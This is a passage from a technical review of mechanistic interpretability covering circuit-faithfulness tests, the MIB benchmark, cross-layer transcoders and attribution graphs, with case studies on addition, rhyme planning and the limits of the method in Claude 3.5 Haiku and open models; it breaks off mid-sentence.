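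An earlier comparison judged three search algorithms against a circuit defined with zero ablation but ran them with resample ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. For example, zero ablation is appropriate if the indirect-object circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if that is taken for granted.

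Two papers from 2026 report similar results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined sets of edges selected by ACDC. Accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99 when the evaluation kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, but between 0.12 and 0.62 when it kept only the selected edges. In *CircuitKIT*, a circuit found by attribution with integrated gradients scored 1.00 in a patching test on the indirect-object task but 0.70 with zero ablation. The circuit contained only 60% of the heads in the published circuit, so high faithfulness doesn't mean that two methods have found the same parts.

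### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score of 87% also needs a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to do better than the model as to do worse.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
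- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers have added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
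| Next argument name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 Small, a real language model, failed every test. The other two discovered circuits came from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, without losing much faithfulness. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' minimality result, which concerned whole heads and required only that each had some effect.

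The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference between the circuit and the model. A circuit that did slightly worse than the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass. Shi and colleagues note that they did not study how often a bad circuit would pass the equivalence or independence test by chance. Failing either test shows that a circuit isn't an exact account, but not how wrong it is.

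The published circuits did better on Shi and colleagues' more lenient tests. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so it is very unlikely to have been found by chance. Surprisingly, removing this circuit using replacement values from altered prompts harmed performance more than replacing the whole model's activations. This did not happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues warn that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

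### A shared benchmark and the current best results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) responded to the lack of common standards with *MIB*, a benchmark that fixes the prompts, the altered prompts, the ablation and the formula for faithfulness. It covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions from the ARC test.

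Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark measures the normalised score f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It uses two summary measures to separate goals that researchers had often confused. CPR is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and it is higher when a method finds parts that help the model do the task. CMD is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, so it is lower when the circuits behave more like the full model. If f is 0.5 for half the range of sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

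In the original comparison, attribution with integrated gradients did best overall. A public competition in 2025 brought some improvements, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, attribute mainly to averaging the rankings of several methods and to discarding edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data. The best CMD scores at that point were as follows, where 0 is ideal and a random ranking scores about 0.7:

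| Task | Best CMD, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.01–0.03 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.04–0.09 |
| ARC, easy questions | 0.03–0.11 |
| ARC, hard questions | 0.18 |

Arora and colleagues reported in January 2026 that, on Llama 3.1, an attribution method called RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two, compared with the methods in the original benchmark.

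These numbers are less impressive if the aim is an explanation someone can read. The calculation uses a linear scale for circuit size, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges account for less than 1% of the area. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 1%, and matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards, would have a CMD of about 0.014. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is about 320 edges, more than ACDC needed for the indirect-object task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examined circuits with 5% of the edges that plain attribution patching found for variants of this task. Their faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.40, even on the same kind of prompt that the method had used to find them.

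Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they had chosen, so they could check whether each method found the right edges. The best method had a 0.81 probability of ranking a real circuit edge above an unrelated one, compared with about 0.5 expected from random guessing. Exact patching of each edge scored only 0.28, perhaps partly because it needs so much compute that they ran it on fewer examples. High faithfulness on the other tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that a method would identify the right edges there.

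### Checks beyond faithfulness

A search algorithm that optimises faithfulness may find a circuit that scores well for the wrong reasons. Khadka therefore added three checks for the trained agent's circuits. Recovery measures how many of the components people had already identified are in the circuit. Necessity tests whether the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, and specificity tests whether a random circuit of the same size would do as well.

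On seven behaviours the agent had not seen in training, faithfulness was between −0.05 and 0.04 after the circuit was removed, and 0.00 for random circuits. Six of these behaviours had known components, and the agent's circuits contained most or all of them, such as 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement. These tests are useful minimum requirements, but the specificity check against random circuits is much easier than Shi and colleagues' comparison, which used random circuits of up to 90% of the model. Recovering the known components is also less impressive than it sounds, since a circuit with several hundred edges can involve a large share of GPT-2 Small's 156 heads and MLP layers.

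Necessity is the check most closely related to self-repair, because backup parts left out of a circuit can take over when the circuit is removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) presents JuntaLearner, a search method that accounts for such interactions by looking for sets of parts whose joint removal destroys the behaviour. On twelve combinations of models and tasks from the benchmark, it did better at this than a competing method, MAttr. JuntaLearner's average CMD was about 0.24, against 0.92 for MAttr, whose circuits often preferred the right answer far more strongly than the model did. These circuits consist of whole heads and MLP layers, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the edge-based results above.

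A circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes. Llama 3.1 gets 122 of the 586 hard ARC questions in the public test set wrong, and a circuit could match the model's average preference while getting different questions wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore separates correct answers from errors when it tests the benchmark's circuits.

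## Tracing one answer with attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes how a model produces a single next token for a single prompt, while the circuits in the benchmark describe how a model handles a whole task. The graph's parts are features rather than large components such as attention heads and MLP layers, so a reader may be able to follow the intermediate steps in words. Ameisen and colleagues published the method in March 2025 and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

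### A transcoder that spans layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can help to reconstruct the output of that MLP layer and of every later one. Let x^ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ, y^ℓ the real output of the MLP there, and a^ℓ the list of feature activations. The encoder and decoder are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

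ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The second line adds up contributions from features in layer ℓ and all earlier layers, so a feature has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

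Here W_dec,i^ℓ is feature i's decoder directions joined into one vector, and the researchers choose λ and c. The tanh function rises quickly and then levels off at 1. If c times the decoder length is 1, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.76 for an activation of 1, 0.995 for an activation of 3, and barely higher for an activation of 6. The total penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. Unlike the penalty in a basic sparse autoencoder, it does little to shrink strong activations.

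Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated further Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the whole chain with features in layer 1. The average path from input to output in the graphs for this analogy fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But if the original model does build up its representation of Copenhagen in stages, the shorter graph hides this.

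The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

### From the replacement model to a graph

Substituting the reconstructions for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Still, errors in early layers feed into later ones, and a replacement that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer.

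Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with two further changes:

1. At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction. Each of these corrections becomes an error node in the graph.
2. They take the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators from the original model's run on the prompt and hold them fixed.

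The local model now reproduces all of the original's activations and logits exactly. This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence for the explanation. Even a transcoder that always output zeros would match, because the error nodes would supply the MLPs' entire output.

Holding attention and normalisation fixed makes the connections between features linear. A head with fixed attention weights only multiplies by constants and adds, as in Elhage and colleagues' analysis of small transformers. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, which is multiplication by a constant once that measure is fixed. The transcoder has already replaced the MLP neurons, so the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold.

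The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is then

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the sum, over every route through attention heads and the residual stream, of how strongly the source's output points in the direction the target reads. Suppose a feature at "Dallas" has an activation of 4 and two heads carry its output to the last position. One head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.5, and what it carries has a dot product of 0.8 with the target's encoder direction. The other gives it a weight of 0.25, with a dot product of −0.4. Then w is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

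The edges entering a feature add up to its value before the threshold, so the graph fully divides that value among its sources. Without freezing, this division would not be unique, because doubling the Dallas feature could also change where the heads attend. But because attention is frozen, the graph shows what a head carried and not why it attended where it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

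### Making the graph readable and testing it

Besides features and error nodes, a graph has nodes for the input tokens and for the most likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues first convert each edge to a share, by dividing its absolute size by the total for all edges entering the same node. A node's influence on the answer is the sum over all paths between them, where each path counts as the product of its shares. For example, if feature u supplies 50% of the answer's input, and feature s supplies 40% of u's input and another 10% of the answer's directly, then s has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. With the shares in a matrix P, one calculation covers paths of every length:

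P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers do the next reduction by hand, labeling the features and merging those with the same role on a given prompt into a supernode. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but they go into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here. The simplified graph has a path from each of the last three words to features for saying its first letter, and from there to "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but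 none of their methods could handle every case. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, say an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the last step is to perturb the original model. The researchers typically set the features in a supernode to the negative of their normal values and compare the effects with the graph. Because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers, the researchers change its output over a range of layers and prevent the MLPs within that range from reacting. They also keep the attention patterns fixed.

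Within the chosen range, this procedure forces the effects on other features to match the direct edges in the graph, whatever the model would otherwise have done, so some of the agreement is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues, who used the method in case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and supernodes before running the perturbations, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

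### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for the last digits of both numbers appears as a grid of dots.

Given "calc: 36+59=", the model answers 95. The graph has separate paths for the last digit and for the rough size of the answer, whereas a person would probably add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1. The table shows the last-digit path and the less precise of the two size paths. In it, _ stands for any digits and ~ means "about".

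| Path | Features for each number | Lookup feature | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | _6 and _9 | _6 + _9 | Ends in 5 |
| Rough size | ~30 and ~59 | ~36 + ~60 | ~92 |

Later features combine the two results into "ends in 95" and then into the answer. A rough estimate is enough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum identifies the right one.

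Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the third column lookup table features, since they work like entries in a memorised addition table. A feature can only add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold, so the model needs this intermediate step. A feature that took two numbers directly as input and fired only when they summed to 5 would have to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the wrong pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four inputs, so the feature's totals for the two wrong pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for the two correct pairs. If both correct pairs exceed the threshold, at least one wrong pair must exceed it too. A feature for one combination, such as _6 + _9, avoids the problem, and a later feature can respond to any combination whose sum ends in 5.

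In the perturbation experiments, suppressing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the ~92 features mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number had the opposite effect. With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, and adding 9 to itself would give the final 8. With "_9" suppressed, adding 6 to itself would give 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments support two largely separate paths, but the graph doesn't explain which wrong digit appears when one of them fails. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such numerology with skepticism.

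The lookup feature for _6 + _9 is also active outside arithmetic prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When they replaced the feature with the one for _9 + _9, the model predicted 1998. This is better evidence for the label than the original prompt gives, because the last digit changed to 8, as the label _9 + _9 implies.

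When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It presumably learned that explanation from text about arithmetic and developed its method of calculation separately during training.

### Two other accounts of addition

Two other groups had studied addition in open models without attribution graphs. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked at individual neurons in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. They found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, in which middle and late MLP layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Many of them followed simple rules, such as one that fired on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range.

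Nikankin and colleagues wrote down several types of rule and counted a neuron as following one if the prompts that activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covered. By this measure, 91% of the important neurons fitted at least one type. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on matching prompts from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other prompts. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many weak rules together favour the right answer, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of sums. Since people chose the rule types, a different set might have divided the neurons differently.

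In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, a number's position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, describes its representation well. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, the same direction as 180°, which is the position of 5. They call the full shape a helix and the procedure of adding angles the Clock algorithm.

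Patching tests support the helix. Copying a number's real representation in GPT-J into a run with a different number raised the logit of the right sum by up to 8.34. Copying only the fitted helix, which has nine components, raised it by up to 7.21. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. Attention heads bring the two numbers' helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the exact calculation that turns two helices into one, which is the central step of their proposed algorithm. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

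Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain why one group found an algorithm and the other did not. Some of the disagreement is about description. A neuron that fires when a sum ends in 5 follows a heuristic in the first account and a wave with period 10 in the second. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku fits parts of both accounts. Its features resemble the heuristics, but it also shows how they connect, which the bag of heuristics does not. Its last-digit and rough-size paths also look like high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. But some important features respond to numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and a sum of a few regular waves can't describe those features.

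### Recalling a state capital in two steps

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method for the Dallas example from the beginning. Besides suppressing the Dallas features and replacing the Texas features with California ones, they tested the other branch of the graph. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened those for saying a capital and for saying "Austin", but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give something other than a capital. The model therefore seems to work out the state and the kind of answer separately before combining them. When they swapped in places that weren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, so the mechanism may be somewhat specific to states.

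Birardi and Paulo tested whether this holds beyond one prompt. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and automatically grouped features by how they responded to several related prompts. For each ordered pair of US states, they suppressed the first state's features, amplified the second's and checked whether the model now gave the second state's capital. It did in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, compared with 0.7% with random features from the same layers. They let attention patterns change during the swaps, which makes the results more convincing than results obtained with frozen attention.

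The 72.8% isn't a clean test of the two-step account, though. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried different combinations of city, state and capital features at several strengths and counted the best result. Amplifying the capital's own features can change the answer without involving any intermediate step. The random features went through the same search, so the comparison shows that the labels matter. Similar swaps worked for 77.8% of pairs in a test on fictional characters and their authors, but for only 41.7% with products and company founders and 18.9% with paintings and painters.

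### Planning a rhyme

A model that writes one token at a time could compose a rhyming line by improvising until the end and then looking for a word that rhymes, or by choosing the last word first and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token, before the second line had begun, although the researchers had expected improvisation. At the newline, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. To test the location, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and switched on a "green" feature at different tokens, one at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they intervened at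 the newline.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In another graph, for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". Lindsey and colleagues then switched on "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the new second line was "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green." The rest of the line changed to fit "green", which a feature that only raised the probability of "green" at the end would not explain.

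They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacked features for the planned words in the rest or the model doesn't always plan, and the graphs can't show which.

### Which models plan ahead

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) distinguish two requirements for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to the word. The rabbit example meets both requirements.

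Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, first on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to output "accountant" should first output "an", not the more common "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably produced "an" when it was correct, and the smallest models always produced "a". The graphs contained features for the planned noun, and switching these off made the successful models worse on "an" examples. Multiplying the features' activations by five often corrected the mid-sized models' mistakes, so those models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

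Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features just raise the logit of "an" directly. They changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, which suggests that the planning features work partly through later features for saying "a" or "an".

The same models planned much less in couplets. Near the end of the second line, features for an approaching line ending cause the larger models to attend back to the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. Changing the sound features at the end of the first line made the largest models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with their normal rhyming rate of about 60%. However, the lines they wrote after this change led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The models therefore planned a sound ahead but showed little sign of writing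 towards a specific word. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model did have features for a specific upcoming word, usually in a short phrase like "in the night".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, searched for the newline mechanism in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, without training any transcoders. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme from the newline position. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced the activations at the newline with those from a prompt with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B responded, switching to the new rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer, averaged over just five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly reacted and kept depending on the last word of the first line.

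This is a clear case of a probe finding information that the model doesn't use at that position. Size alone also doesn't determine where a model plans, since the largest Llama model is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B. In the Gemma model, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline. Changing any one head alone had no measurable effect. Changing all five along the relevant path recovered about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline.

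### How often it works, and for whom

Lindsey and colleagues selected successful cases to publish, and describe them as existence proofs. They estimate informally that the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and they are the people who know it best. They say that even for the successful prompts, their accounts cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Other researchers could soon try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced the release of *circuit-tracer*, a library that computes and displays graphs for open models and lets users test the graphs by changing feature values. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts a version that runs in a browser, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a separate implementation.

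Training the transcoders was a bigger obstacle. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides an open library for this training. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Many university groups can afford this, but the model is tiny by current standards, and the number of decoder directions grows quickly with the number of layers.

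Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compares the method with an earlier analysis of GPT-2 Small. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that help the model complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. These neurons adjust to the starting year, promoting the years after it and suppressing those before. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and found several that respond to larger numbers in a sequence, including one that recognised a date in Roman numerals. But some of the most influential features promoted roughly the same late years whatever the starting year, so they would promote 1762 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years between 1706 and 1714. Goodfire selected the features from the graph of a single prompt with the year 1711, which probably explains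 some of the narrowness. The graph still led to useful features, but they divide up the comparison differently from the model's neurons.

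## Where attribution graphs are incomplete or unfaithful

An attribution graph can leave out part of what the model does, or it can show steps that occur in the transcoder but not in the model. Anthropic gave examples of both problems when it published the method, and later work has made the second look more serious.

### What frozen attention hides

The method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can't show why a head attended to one token and not another. On some prompts, that is exactly what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features for saying "Sally", which shows only that the model said "Sally" because the word was in the prompt. It omits the step in which induction heads find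 the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had traced that step in small models in 2021, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might be a kind of regression.

Asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, the model answers B. The attribution graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but doesn't show why the model didn't choose A or C. Ameisen and colleagues searched by hand and found three features that seem to fire on the correct option. Interventions showed that these features matter, but the graph had not shown them. They report that on many prompts this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

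Four months later, Kamath and colleagues added an explanation of attention. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on only two vectors, the residual stream at the position that is attending (the query side) and at the position that may receive attention (the key side):

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

A sparse autoencoder can write each vector as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for every pair of features:

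score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms with a bias or an error

Here a_i and b_j are the activations of a query-side and a key-side feature, and d_i and d_j are their directions. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the bracket equals 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Researchers can rank the pairs by the size of their contributions and read the features' labels.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each edge of the graph. The number of possible routes through heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no route passes through more than one head. Because this method doesn't use transcoders, its edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only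 for the prompt being studied.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that attend back to "Sally" seem to respond to names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. The heads that carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally" respond to a first name on the query side and a title on the key side. These patterns are more specific than the rule for small models, where one head attends to the previous token and another matches any repeated token. However, the analysis ignored positional information, so the simpler rule may also operate.

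When Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red, features on "banana" fed a "plausible properties" feature in the first case and a "discordant statements" feature in the second. They had expected the model to recall the colour and compare. The difference between the two cases lay mostly in which attention heads carried the information. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The original kind of attribution graph doesn't show which heads carry the information, so it would have shown similar banana features leading to opposite answers without explaining why.

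The extension explains attention scores but not the whole attention pattern, because a head may attend to one position due to low scores at others. It also produces a very large number of feature pairs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* instead replaces the attention layers with sparse heads. Together with transcoders, these heads recovered an induction circuit, but in a model with only two layers.

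### Error nodes, silent features and wrong labels

For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues could show that the heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, but not how the model works out that 1945 is correct. Error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens, and tracing stops at an error node because it has no incoming edges.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the error is worse on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team could not identify what triggered the refusal. In a joint 2025 report on Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations also found that error nodes often hide the important part of a circuit.

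Standard attribution graphs also contain only active features, so they can't show why a feature stayed off, even when that matters to the explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone it doesn't know, researchers have to explain why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They can add an inactive feature that they suspect matters, but there are tens of millions to choose from. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining features that were active in at least one of the two. This method requires a good guess about which contrast matters, whereas a main attraction of the graphs is that researchers can explore them without a hypothesis.

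A wrong label can also remove a step from the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues first read the "_6 + _9" feature as "sum ends in 5". If they had kept that label, the addition graph would have seemed to go straight from the two digits to the last digit of the sum, without the lookup step. Suppressing the feature would probably not have exposed the mistake, since under either label we would expect the model to get the final 5 wrong.

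### Scoring a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. Both use the normalised edges from pruning, where the inputs to each node add up to 1. Every path traced back from the answer ends at either an input token or an error node, and the replacement score is the share of the path weight that ends at input tokens. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the answer.

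Suppose a path runs from an input token through four features to the answer. The answer and each feature get 90% of their input from the previous step and 10% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, because 10% of the remaining path weight goes to errors at each of the five steps.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores probably differ so much because graphs from ordinary transcoders have longer paths.

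Pruning lowers both scores, because the nodes it removes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues report the cost for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Share of influence that pruning keeps | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Most published diagrams show fewer than 55 nodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their final, hand-simplified diagrams, so nobody knows how much of the computation those diagrams cover. The diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for recognising a maths problem.

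### Perturbing the stand-in and the model

A graph could score 1 on both measures and still be wrong about the original model, because both scores measure only the replacement model. The easiest check is to compare the two models' outputs. Without error correction, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on about half of the selected prompts, and Barez and colleagues still gave that figure in November 2026. The match rate depends heavily on the prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched on 98.7% of tokens in prompts from that paper's own tasks.

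*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* concludes from this close match that poor transcoders weren't the reason a certain circuit was missing from the small model, but that doesn't follow. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that matching outputs is a behavioural test, so two different mechanisms with the same outputs would both pass it. The objection is right about output matching, but Ameisen and colleagues also tested mechanistic faithfulness, their term for whether the stand-in and the model respond the same way to deliberate changes in their internal values.

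In one test, researchers removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered all the effects correctly by size. This is fairly good, but the test ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, and it used the patching procedure that makes direct effects agree with the graph almost automatically.

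In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so about 36% of the squared length of each was perpendicular to the other. In subsequent layers, the directions gradually drifted further apart and the sizes diverged badly. Larger dictionaries did somewhat worse. They suspect that much of the error in size arises because the frozen normalisation can't rescale the vector after the change.

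The interventions in the case studies could succeed despite these results because they were a much less demanding test. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features, checked whether other groups went up or down, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. A graph makes far more detailed predictions about how each feature affects every later one, and the evidence for those predictions is weak beyond a few layers.

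### How a transcoder can get the right output in the wrong way

Training rewards a transcoder for reproducing outputs with few active features. Nothing in that goal requires the same method as the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how the two can come apart in a case where the right answer is known. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

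y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random, mostly zero inputs finds this solution. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. The correct solution needs three active features for p, one for each 1. The transcoder can satisfy the sparsity penalty better with a single feature that recognises p and outputs p:

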